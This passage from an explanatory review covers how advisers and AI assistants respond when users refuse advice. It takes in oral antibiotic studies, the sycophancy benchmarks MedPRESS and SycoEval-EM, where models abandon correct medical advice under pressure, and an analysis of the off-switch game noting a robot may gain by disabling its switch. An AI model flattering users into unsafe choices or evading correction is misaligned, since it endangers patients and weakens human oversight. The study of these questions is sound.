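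Marks, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Partial Oral Antibiotic Treatment for Persons Who Inject Drugs*, tested that assumption with the records of 293 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, counting readmissions for any reason within 90 days. Wildenthal, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Outcomes of Partial Oral Antibiotic Treatment for Complicated S. aureus Bacteremia*, studied patients at the same hospital whose bloodstream infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* had spread or settled in places such as the heart or spine. They counted a readmission or death only if doctors who reviewed the case attributed it to the original infection.

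| Treatment | Marks and colleagues: patients | Readmitted | Wildenthal and colleagues: patients | Infection returned or patient died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full intravenous course in hospital | 143 | 31.5% | 122 | 10.7% |
| Part of the course, then tablets | 83 | 32.5% | 69 | 13.0% |
| Part of the course, no tablets | 67 | 68.7% | 36 | 44.4% |

The group sizes for the 2020 study can be calculated from its published counts and percentages. The 43 readmissions in the first group, given in the paper's summary, don't quite fit, because they would be 30.1% of 143.

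In both studies, patients who left with tablets did about as well as those who stayed, and far better than those who left with nothing. After adjusting for other differences, Marks and colleagues found that patients without tablets returned to hospital at 2.32 times the rate of those who finished the intravenous course (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 3.82). For patients with tablets, the ratio was 0.99 (0.62 to 1.62). They calculated that giving tablets to three patients would prevent one readmission. Doctors at Barnes-Jewish began to offer tablets to patients who wanted to finish treatment at home.

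The calculation assumes that the tablets caused the difference, but nobody assigned patients to the groups at random. A patient who walks out at night can't collect a prescription, but one who discusses leaving with a doctor can, and may also be more likely to look after the infection in other ways. In the 2022 study, 70% of those who left with tablets had seen an addiction specialist, compared with 39% of those who left without them. The patients with tablets were also nearly twice as likely to be receiving medication for opioid addiction. Marks and colleagues had found that patients who saw an addiction specialist were readmitted less often, so some of the apparent benefit of tablets may come from addiction care.

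After Wildenthal and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded between groups, patients who left without tablets still had 6.7 times the odds of failure of those who left with them, though the confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 25.8. The odds of failure did not differ significantly between tablets and the full intravenous course, but those two groups had only 22 failures combined, so the odds with tablets could still be nearly four times as high.

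The timing of the refusal also mattered. If patients left before antibiotics had cleared the bacteria from their blood, treatment failed in every case without tablets and in two of four cases with them. Patients who had at least ten days of effective intravenous treatment before switching to tablets did about as well as those who finished the full course. A patient who wants to leave on day four might therefore gain a lot by staying another week, even if they won't stay for six.

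### Does the result hold up?

Two features of the 2022 study bias it in opposite directions. It began counting at discharge and excluded patients who died in hospital. Patients on the full course spent about six weeks there, so more of their deaths could go uncounted, which makes intravenous treatment look better. *Early Oral Antibiotic Switch in Staphylococcus aureus Bacteraemia*, the protocol for a trial of switching to tablets early, raises the same problem. The hospital also lost touch with 22% of patients who left without tablets but only 7% of those who left with them, so it may have missed some deaths in the group that was already doing worst.

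A third study from St. Louis, *Patients with serious injection drug use related infections*, comes closest to testing a planned fallback. The hospital offered antibiotic tablets to every patient who left early, at discharge or straight afterwards through a telemedicine clinic. It also provided health coaches, a therapist, a case manager and free follow-up. Readmission rates did not differ significantly between the 105 patients who left with tablets and the 61 who completed intravenous treatment. Staff documented that 67% of those who left had taken their antibiotics and 7.6% had not, which leaves about a quarter unknown. These patients followed through more often than the Boston prescribers, who carried out only about a third of the monitoring they had promised, but the patients had far more help.

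The three studies come from one hospital and overlapping years, and most of the patients with tablets in the 2022 study had taken part in the same support programme, so the studies don't independently confirm one another. The fallback that worked combined tablets with support, so a hospital that hands over only a prescription may get worse results.

Other evidence is mixed. *Risk for Early and Late Readmission for Serious Injection-Related Infections* followed 1,618 patients in four hospital systems and also found more readmissions among those who left early or didn't finish intravenous treatment. But unlike Marks and colleagues, it found no link between seeing an addiction specialist and readmission. Among patients who returned with an infection, 46% had a new one, typically about four months later. No course of tablets for the first infection could have prevented those readmissions, so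 counting readmissions for any reason is a crude measure of the fallback.

*Partial Oral Versus Intravenous Antibiotic Therapy for Endocarditis* gives more reason for caution. It covers 236 patients with infected heart valves, whether or not they injected drugs. Within 90 days, 8.6% of those who switched to tablets (about eight patients) had died or relapsed, compared with 3.5% (about five) of those who had only intravenous treatment. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). A large randomized trial called POET found no difference between the two treatments, but only 1% of POET's patients had a history of injecting drugs and none had MRSA, the antibiotic-resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, according to *Optimizing Treatment of Infective Endocarditis in Patients Who Inject Drugs*.

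Doctors also disagree about who should get tablets. *Oral antibiotic therapy in people who inject drugs (PWID) with bacteraemia* proposes considering them only when standard intravenous treatment poses an unacceptably high risk to the patient's health. Wildenthal and colleagues would offer intravenous treatment to everyone and tablets to anyone who declines it. The disagreement is partly about what to compare tablets with, because a patient who is willing to stay can have a proven treatment instead, while one who is leaving anyway would otherwise get no treatment.

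In the 2022 figures, the full course lowered the failure rate by 34 percentage points compared with leaving without tablets, and tablets lowered it by 31. If every patient who wants to leave would accept tablets, a hospital that withheld them to make patients stay would have fewer failures only if it persuaded more than 93% of those patients to finish the course. If confounding explains half of the tablets' apparent benefit, the hospital would still have to persuade about 46%.

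According to Arena, Vanhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Oral Antimicrobial Therapy Offers in Hospitalized Persons Who Inject Drugs*, national guidelines suggest considering tablets as soon as a patient is stable, so that nobody leaves without antibiotics. Doctors have been slow to adopt this approach. *Low Use of Oral Antibiotics for People Hospitalized with Serious Injection-Related Infections* found that doctors in the same four hospital systems planned treatment with tablets for only 17% of patients, and that the share fell between 2018 and 2022.

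### What AI assistants do when users push back

A doctor in St. Louis who offers tablets after a patient refuses the recommended care still believes that the infection is dangerous. AI assistants, by contrast, often change their assessment of a risk when a user argues with them. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tests how safely language models reply to a user who holds an unsafe medical belief. It uses 600 scripts, each with five messages from the user. A third of the scripts concern symptoms that need medical attention, which the user resists seeking. The others concern unsuitable medicines and risky self-care. Joy and Farhan ran the scripts on 20 configurations of language models with four sets of instructions, which produced 48,000 conversations. A physician had checked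 the safe answer for every script, and another language model labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or ambiguous.

| Message | What the user does | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

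The models usually gave the right advice first and then abandoned it. At the third message, 46.3% of replies were ambiguous, often mentioning a risk without clearly rejecting the belief, so the dip there was not a recovery. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain the painkiller acetaminophen, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave three safe replies, then gave in when the user cited outside evidence.

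Resistance to care was the hardest category. Models agreed with the unsafe belief in 55.5% of replies about symptoms, and did so at least once in 91.0% of those conversations. The best model overall, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed in 21.9% of all its replies, but still agreed at least once in half of its conversations. When models had no other special instructions, telling them not to be sycophantic lowered the rate of agreement from 58.0% to 43.9%. Joy and Farhan also let four models reason longer before answering, which helped three and made the fourth worse.

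These rates may not apply to the strongest current assistants. Most of the models were small or openly available, and Joy and Farhan couldn't afford to test more of the leading commercial ones. The scripts are also more relentless than many real users would be. The labels look reasonably sound, since two people who checked 100 conversations agreed closely with the automated judge, though all 100 came from a single model.

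In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model played an emergency patient who could respond to what the doctor said. The patient wanted an unnecessary brain scan, antibiotic or opioid painkiller and never accepted a refusal. Nineteen models, including the one that played the patient, played the doctor, with the relevant guideline in their instructions. Each of the 1,425 conversations lasted ten exchanges. The doctor gave in to 44.0% of requests for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids.

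Rates varied widely between models. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time, including two that never did, while six gave in more than half the time. It made little difference whether the patient expressed fear, cited a study or simply persisted. Peng and colleagues tested the models in October 2025, so newer ones may behave differently, but the two that never gave in show that an assistant can hold its position through ten rounds of pressure.

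Under the General Medical Council's rules, a doctor can decline a patient's demand for too much care. But a patient who wants too little care, such as one who won't go to hospital, has the final say, so an assistant needs to do more than hold its position.

### Giving in and offering a fallback

An assistant that offers a fallback helps the user with a different course of action but keeps its assessment of the danger, while one that gives in changes that assessment without new evidence.

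Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for half an hour and he is sweating. The assistant tells him to call an ambulance, and he replies that he won't. An assistant that gives in might write, "You know your body best. Get some rest and see your doctor in the morning." It would have changed its advice from calling an ambulance to seeing a doctor the next day, even though he has said nothing new about his symptoms.

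A better assistant might answer, "An ambulance is still the safest choice, because the crew can treat you on the way. What's stopping you from calling one?" He says he is still paying for the last one. The assistant replies, "Then the next safest option is for someone else to drive you to the nearest emergency department now. Please don't drive yourself. Is anyone nearby?" He says his neighbour is at home. "Ask her right away. If she can't leave immediately, or you feel worse on the way, call the ambulance."

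It is worth taking a few seconds to ask why he refused, because cost rules out the ambulance, but he could still get a lift to the hospital. If he had said it was only heartburn, he would be disputing the assessment and would probably refuse the lift too.

An assistant should sometimes change its mind. It would have strong new evidence if the man added that a hospital examined him an hour ago, found nothing wrong with his heart and told him to expect some discomfort. "I had this last year and it went away" is much weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of an emergency at 20%. Suppose also that 30% of people with harmless chest pain would say this, compared with 20% of people having an emergency. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls only to about 14%, which is still far too high for him to wait until morning. His worry about the bill doesn't change the 20% estimate if people in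 both groups are equally likely to mention money.

In MedPRESS, most models first gave in when the patient cited personal experience. A patient's history can be good evidence, as when a prescriber overrides a drug-interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But the models mistakenly treated one uneventful outcome as proof that the patient's belief was safe.

The benchmark can't always distinguish a model that gives in from one that offers a fallback. Its rules count a reply as unsafe if it includes a warning but also gives practical support for the unsafe belief. The table below lists replies the man with chest pain might get, and the last column shows how the rules would probably classify each one.

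| Reply | Response | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| "You need an ambulance." | Repeats the advice | Safe |
| "An ambulance is safest. If you won't call one, get your neighbour to drive you now." | Offers a substitute | Safe |
| "You need to go. If you stay, don't be alone, and call if it gets worse." | Offers a mitigation | Unsafe |
| "It's up to you." | Withdraws | Ambiguous |
| "It's probably nothing. See how you feel tomorrow." | Gives in | Unsafe |

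The third reply is roughly what an emergency doctor owes a patient who has refused everything else. But Joy and Farhan had a reason to be strict, because many of the unsafe replies mentioned a risk, then gave the user permission to go ahead and advice on what to watch for. Their users also ask the assistant to agree with them, not to help after a final decision, so advice on monitoring is more likely to sound like approval.

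Probably few of the failures were mitigations. The judge had to explain each label, and nearly all of its explanations for the 121,207 unsafe replies described the model as endorsing the belief or making it seem reasonable. But the judge's rules used similar language, so its explanations are not independent evidence.

Neither benchmark scores the quality of the fallback. SycoEval-EM comes closer, because it counts a refusal as appropriate only if the doctor addresses the patient's concern and adds an explanation, another treatment or advice on when to seek help. An explanation alone meets the second requirement, so a doctor who offers no alternative can get the same score as one with an excellent plan.

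Researchers could score the assessment and the fallback separately. For the assessment, they could use a method from *BayesBench* (2026), in which a model reads a conversation and rates how urgently the person needs care, choosing from four answers that range from "emergency" to "routine". One of the paper's patient types plays down symptoms and resists advice to seek care. Researchers could collect a rating before and after a refusal that contained no medical information. A less urgent second rating would show that the refusal alone had changed the model's assessment. Clinicians could then rate the fallback on whether it addressed the user's objection, how quickly it would get the person to supervised care, and whether it stayed above the safety floor.

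Such a test should also vary who is typing. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) deals with sycophancy when a caregiver, rather than the patient, is talking to the assistant. If a son writes that his mother doesn't need an ambulance, she may not have refused one herself, so the assistant should ask whether she can answer for herself.

### What OpenAI says about professional and crisis help

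OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. That means the 988 crisis line in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. A user who replies "I'm not calling a hotline" has refused this primary recommendation, and repeating the number doesn't address their reason for refusing.

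Other statements from the company suggest a possible fallback, though they aren't rules for when a user declines help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that ChatGPT can guide people towards friends, family or a mental health professional. Someone who won't talk to a stranger on a helpline might agree to call a sister. The company has also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests. That is a reason for ChatGPT not to offer itself as the substitute, even though a user who has turned down everyone else may want it to.

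The general rules also allow a fallback. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow users' instructions except in certain categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can. An assistant that declines to help a man with chest pain wait until morning, but helps him find a lift, fits that description.

A refusal may also emerge gradually, as a user finds a new reason to reject each suggestion. OpenAI describes using "safety summaries" to recognise risks that become clear only over the course of a conversation. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with and without the summaries. That result doesn't show how well ChatGPT responds to someone who has declined help. The work also covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it would not apply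 to the man with chest pain.

The rules of informed refusal are harder to apply to a suicidal crisis than to chest pain or an infected heart valve. They assume that the patient has the capacity to decide, which the crisis may have impaired. A doctor can assess capacity face to face and call in a colleague, but a chatbot can judge it only from the user's messages.

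## When should the assistant insist, give way or act on its own?

Each further attempt to persuade a user takes time and patience that might do more good elsewhere. An assistant should repeat its advice only if doing so has a fair chance of changing the user's mind and the change would matter. It should give way to users who probably know better. Acting without the user is the hardest response to justify. The best-established system that does so, on fighter aircraft, takes control only in the last moments before a crash.

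### When another attempt is worthwhile

Insisting is worthwhile if

q × G > C

where q is the probability that another attempt changes the user's mind, G is how much better the outcome would then be, and C is the cost of the attempt in delay, irritation and lost trust.

G measures how much better the primary recommendation is than what the assistant could otherwise achieve, which is usually a fallback and not the default outcome. In the earlier example, the refused recommendation was worth 100 and the milder default outcome 20, a difference of 80. But the best single fallback was worth 62, so persuading the user would gain only 38. Another attempt with a 15% chance of success is worth 12 points without a fallback and 5.7 with one. An assistant with a good fallback therefore has less reason to insist.

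G also shrinks if the refusal has made the assistant less sure of its advice. Suppose persuading the user gains 38 points if the advice is right and loses 30 if it is wrong. The expected gain from changing the user's mind is 31.2 points if the assistant is still 90% sure, but 10.8 if it is only 60% sure. With a 15% chance of persuading the user, the expected gain from trying is 4.7 points in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If the attempt carries a 3-point penalty, only the more confident assistant should make it.

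The chance of success probably falls with each attempt. The first repetition may reach users who misheard or misunderstood, but later ones mostly reach users who have made up their minds. If the next three attempts have a 20%, 10% and 5% chance of success, and success is worth 40 points, their expected gains are 8, 4 and 2 points. If each attempt also has a 3-point downside, the assistant should try twice more and then stop.

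Delay is most harmful in the air. In the simplified collision example, reversing the advisory 10 seconds before closest approach instead of 20 would reduce separation by 500 feet. Repeating advice to a doctor does much less harm, and the software can often wait for a quieter moment.

The assistant can give way if the user can still change course later. For example, a doctor can cancel a drug order the next morning when a test result arrives. Some actions, such as landing a plane, can't be undone, so the assistant should give its clearest warning while the user can still turn back.

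The same chance of harm also justifies more insistence when it falls on people who had no say in the decision. A patient who declines surgery risks their own life, while a pilot who ignores a collision advisory also risks the lives of the passengers and everyone in the other aircraft.

The chance that refused advice was right depends on how much the user knows and how often the system is wrong. In the practices that Nanji and colleagues studied, doctors were usually right to override allergy alerts and usually wrong to override kidney alerts. In practices like these, software should hardly ever repeat an allergy alert, but a second kidney alert might be worth the irritation.

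Sometimes rules determine how much insistence is allowed. They limit how hard a clinician can press a patient, but they let collision-avoidance equipment keep repeating an advisory that pilots have to follow.

### The time cost of rejected advice

Even good advice can leave users worse off if they spend time considering it and then reject it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, work that dates from the late 1980s, give an example with invented figures. A computer aid solves 70% of problems correctly, and its user solves 60% when working alone. The user considers the aid's advice every time and accepts it half the time. After rejecting it, the user has less time left and solves only 40% of problems. Together they get

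0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

or 55% right. The user would do better without the aid, even though the aid is the more accurate of the two.

In general, if the user accepts a share *a* of the advice, the result is a × A + (1 − a) × r, where A is the aid's accuracy and r is the user's accuracy after rejecting advice. This is worse than the user's unaided accuracy, U, whenever

a < (U − r) ÷ (A − r)

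In the example, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, so a user who accepts less than two-thirds of the advice should ignore the aid altogether. If considering the advice took less time and left the user 50% accurate after rejecting it, the threshold would be one half.

These calculations assume that the user can't tell good advice from bad. Lehner and colleagues also consider users who can tell the difference, and users who can predict when they will fail without help.

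| How the user treats the advice | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Considers it and accepts half, regardless of quality | 55% |
| Ignores it | 60% |
| Accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 66% |
| Accepts all of it | 70% |
| Consults the aid only when expecting to fail alone, and predicts this correctly 70% of the time | 74% |

A user with moderate judgement benefits from having the aid, but would still do better to accept all its recommendations. Deciding beforehand whether to consult the aid works best because the user spends no time on it when they choose not to consult it. Lehner and colleagues assume for simplicity that this decision is instant.

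The 66% also depends on the user and the aid failing on different problems. If the aid can solve every problem that the user can, a user who correctly rejects wrong advice will still get the answer wrong. Lehner and colleagues found that this usually made little difference, but their example leaves the user's accuracy at 60% after a rejection. If it drops to 40%, as in the rest of the analysis, the 66% falls to 61%.

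The same arithmetic applies to repeating the advice. Suppose users who refuse a second time are then right only 20% of the time. If users reject advice regardless of its quality, the rejected advice is right 70% of the time, and a second attempt helps only if it persuades more than 40% of those who refused. If users accept 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the advice they reject is right only half the time, and a second attempt must persuade more than two-thirds of them. For comparison, the INSPIRE prompt persuaded doctors to switch antibiotics for one patient in eight. An assistant may do more good by helping with the user's own plan instead, for instance by finding a test result they need.

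Lehner and colleagues recommend teaching users how the aid works and having it flag cases where it is likely to be wrong. In an earlier study by Lehner and Zirk, even a basic understanding of an expert system could greatly improve performance. But the table also gives a reason to leave the user out, since a user who accepts everything contributes nothing and still gets 70%.

### The case for giving way

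*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine does better by leaving the decision to a person. In the model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for them. Switching off has a value of 0, and the action has a value U, which may be positive or negative.

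Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 on average if the person knows the action's value and chooses rationally, because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

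Human error weakens this result. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure of a good result should wait only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer to anyone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever the person errs.

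Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a less crude model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability π that the person allows the action is

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β at 5, the person allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time, but an action worth 1 only 55% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

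Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person pressed the switch at random.

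Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the child couldn't recognise or respond to a fault, so the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off when it is too certain of what they want and knows they are irrational.

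Refusing an assistant's advice is like pressing the off switch. The model supports giving way to a cardiologist who knows the patient when the software has only a general rule about two drugs. It gives much less support for giving way to a flight crew that ignores a collision advisory, because following the advisory is almost certainly right and far more valuable than refusing, and the crew can't reliably identify the other aircraft by eye.

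A designer can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More doubt made it easier to correct but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The model covers only one decision and treats the person as the only source of information. A robot that could learn more elsewhere might have a reason to disable the switch, collect the information and decide for itself. A medical assistant with access to laboratory results is in a similar position, so the theorem does not guarantee that it should always defer to the doctor.

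### The case for acting without the user

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn or become too disoriented to know which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Warnings did not solve the problem because an unconscious pilot can't respond to them. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot.

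The system projects the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain and simulates a recovery. In the recovery that Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* describes, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs. The system starts the real manoeuvre at the last instant when it would still avoid the ground.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the designers' three principles for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. It makes sense to rank avoiding collision below not impeding the pilot, because pilots can switch the system off and would have a reason to do so if it kept interrupting their work.

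To find out what pilots would regard as an interruption, the developers of Auto GCAS had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but the developers measured it by time. The system has to act after the point when pilots would no longer regard a recovery as premature and before the point when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call this interval a nuisance budget.

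The recovery also has to be aggressive, because a gentle one would have to start earlier. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formally requires at least one control input to reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach, since a recovery that never needs full control could have started later.

Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the danger grows, so the pilot can see a recovery coming. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Some of the same features could also encourage recklessness. A pilot who expects the system to save them might fly closer to the ground, using the arrowheads as a guide.

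Developers tested the idea in flight for decades. Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years on one experimental F-16, including one in 1995 that prevented the loss of the aircraft. A later test programme initially left the crew at least four seconds to react and recover, then reduced that margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that pilots can override the collision avoidance system, which it credits with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service. The total has risen slowly from the 11 pilots and 10 aircraft reported in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, which dates the latest rescue to July 2020. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed's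 Israeli arm still put the total at no fewer than 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The US Navy is also about to install it on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't show how often pilots overrode it or switched it off. Some of the pilots might have recovered unaided, but others plainly could not have. In one case Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot had lost consciousness and his F-16 was heading for the ground when the system began to level the wings. He came round during the recovery and pulled up harder.

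Auto GCAS can act without asking because it waits until only the hardest possible pull-up will avoid the ground. A pilot in a steep dive at several thousand feet may have a good reason for it, but by the time the system acts, almost no pilot has a plan that it could spoil. In terms of the off-switch game, the system's action is almost certainly right, and the pilot's failure to pull up is much more likely to be a mistake than a decision. The intervention is also brief, so a mistaken one usually does the pilot little harm.

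Conditions are less favourable in civilian aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), which the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy, proposes a version for light aircraft. Autopilots in these aircraft generally command less than 2 g, so the aircraft need more time to clear the ground. Based on limited flight tests, LeClair and colleagues judge it acceptable for the system to act while an unaware, disoriented pilot still has 4 to 10 seconds to react. But with ten seconds left, a pilot flying through a mountain valley may well have a plan for avoiding the terrain. A system that can choose between several escape routes can wait longer, because one may stay open after the others have closed.

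LeClair and colleagues also propose a standard for when a machine may take over. The system must be more likely to avoid the ground than an average pilot with the same time left. It must also prevent more crashes than it causes, and the pilot must be able to disconnect it at once. They note that operators often ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off too frequently. Airline pilots may resist even a reliable system, and NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, lists pilots' insistence on final authority among the issues for using Auto GCAS on airliners.

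### Silence and an explicit no

Some cars also act on their own when the driver is inactive. If a driver stops steering, Volkswagen's Emergency Assist sounds warnings and brakes briefly to jolt the car. If the driver still doesn't respond, it switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop. The driver can take back control by steering, braking or accelerating.

Aircraft have a similar last resort for pilots who can no longer fly. AVweb's *Skyryse Plans 'Universal' Autoland for Helicopters, Airplanes* reports that Garmin's Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air in Colorado in December 2025 after a problem with cabin pressure. Skyryse is planning a version that a pilot or passenger could activate in a helicopter or an aeroplane.

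Repeated silence is evidence that something is wrong with the user. Suppose that one in 1,000 drivers who trigger a first warning is incapacitated, and that a healthy driver misses any given warning 10% of the time. About one healthy driver in 1,000 will miss three warnings in a row, so a driver who has missed three has about a 50% chance of being incapacitated. After a fourth missed warning, the chance is about 91%. In practice it would rise more slowly, because a driver who missed one warning while absorbed in a phone call is likely to miss the next. But each unanswered warning makes stopping the car easier to justify, even though a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

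An explicit no, unlike no response, shows that the user is conscious, has received the advice and has some intention of their own. If a driver turns off the lane-keeping function and carries on driving, there are no grounds for the car to treat them as unconscious. Repeating a warning more loudly makes sense when the user may not have heard it, but a user who has said no needs a reason to reconsider or a fallback.

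An assistant can sometimes be justified in overriding what looks like a deliberate refusal. For example, a disoriented pilot may push the nose down because they believe the aircraft is climbing. Auto GCAS still takes over, because hardly anyone would choose to crash. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patient who declines surgery, since many people knowingly accept the risk of going without it.

Silence can also mean that the message never arrived, or that the user has lost interest. If a man with chest pain stops answering a health assistant, he may have collapsed, or he may have closed the app and gone to hospital. The assistant can send another message, but it shouldn't assume that he has refused. If it can call for help, the best time to get his permission is at the start of the conversation. Similarly, the A380's automatic runway braking works only if the crew have armed it beforehand.

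### Does a fallback weaken the first recommendation?

The main objection to offering fallbacks is that people who would have accepted the best option may settle for an easier one. Research on consumer choice gives this objection some support. In 1989, Itamar Simonson showed that people are more likely to choose a product when it lies between two extremes. If an assistant offers a choice between going to hospital now, seeing a doctor this afternoon and waiting until tomorrow, the afternoon appointment may look like a sensible compromise even when going to hospital is much safer.

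Users may be more likely to accept a lesser option if the assistant offers it after they refuse a greater one. In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with about 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. This may be partly due to anchoring, in which people compare later options with the first one they hear. But Cialdini and colleagues thought the students agreed because the researchers had reduced their request and the students felt they should concede something in return. A patient may not feel that obligation to software.

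*Effect of Sequential or Active Choice for Colorectal Cancer Screening Outreach* (Mehta, Induru and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches directly in a trial that randomly assigned 438 patients overdue for bowel cancer screening to three equal groups. All received a letter with a number to call for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The first group received only this letter and a reminder. In the second group, patients who had not arranged a colonoscopy within four weeks also received a stool test to do at home. The third group received the stool test with the first letter. A colonoscopy requires unpleasant preparation but may be needed only every ten years. The stool test is easier, but patients have to repeat it every year.

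| Offer | Had a colonoscopy within six months | Did the stool test | Had any screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy only | 15.8% | 2.7% | 18.5% |
| Colonoscopy, then stool test after four weeks | 11.0% | 8.9% | 19.2% |
| Both at once | 9.6% | 13.7% | 23.3% |

The objection looks sound on these figures. Colonoscopy rates were lower in the groups offered the easier test, and lowest in the group that received both offers at once. The total number of people screened did not rise by a statistically significant amount in either group. Compared with the group offered colonoscopy alone, the group offered the stool test later had seven fewer colonoscopies and nine more stool tests, so the later offer was worthwhile only if one stool test is worth more than 78% of a colonoscopy. The group offered both at once had nine fewer colonoscopies and 16 more stool tests, which lowers the threshold to 56%.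 A single stool test is probably worth less than 56% of a colonoscopy, although one repeated every year might be worth more.

But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Mehta and colleagues found a clear drop in the share of screened patients who had chosen colonoscopy, from 85% to 57% and 41%. That share would fall even if nobody gave up a colonoscopy, because the stool test gets more people screened. The number of colonoscopies is a better measure of the harm, and the differences in that number (23 against 16 and 14) could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2 and 0.1).

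Other studies that Mehta and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, sending a stool test to people who had not responded to an invitation for a different bowel examination increased participation. In another, offering a choice raised screening at first, but after three years it had no advantage over offering colonoscopy alone. In two studies from the same health system, about 29% of patients who received only the stool test completed it, a higher share than was screened in any of the three groups here. The harder option may have put some people off screening altogether, though the patients came from different practices.

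The trial also tested what to do about silence more than what to do about refusal. When researchers interviewed 26 of the patients afterwards, only 15 remembered receiving the letter. Someone who never opened the first letter has not rejected a colonoscopy, and sending them an easier test gives up on the better one too soon. An assistant that can distinguish silence from refusal could send a reminder to people who haven't replied and offer the fallback to those who have refused.

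Whether the assistant should wait to mention the fallback depends on how many people would settle for it and how many would leave before hearing about it. Suppose the best option is worth 100 points, the fallback 60 and doing nothing 0. Mentioning both at once loses 40 points for each person who would have taken the best option but settles for the fallback. Waiting loses 60 points for each person who would have taken the fallback but leaves first. Waiting is therefore better if the people who would settle outnumber those who would leave by more than three to two. Few people leave a conversation between messages, so the assistant can usually wait for a refusal before mentioning the fallback. A clinic that can send only one letter has more reason to mention both options.

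### Limits on persuasion

An assistant that waits one message before mentioning a fallback is choosing the order of the options, but it misleads the user if it says that hospital is the only safe choice when a clinic would do. It should answer truthfully if the user asks about alternatives, and mention the fallback before the user leaves or does something irreversible. A patient who doesn't know about a reasonable alternative can't give informed consent.

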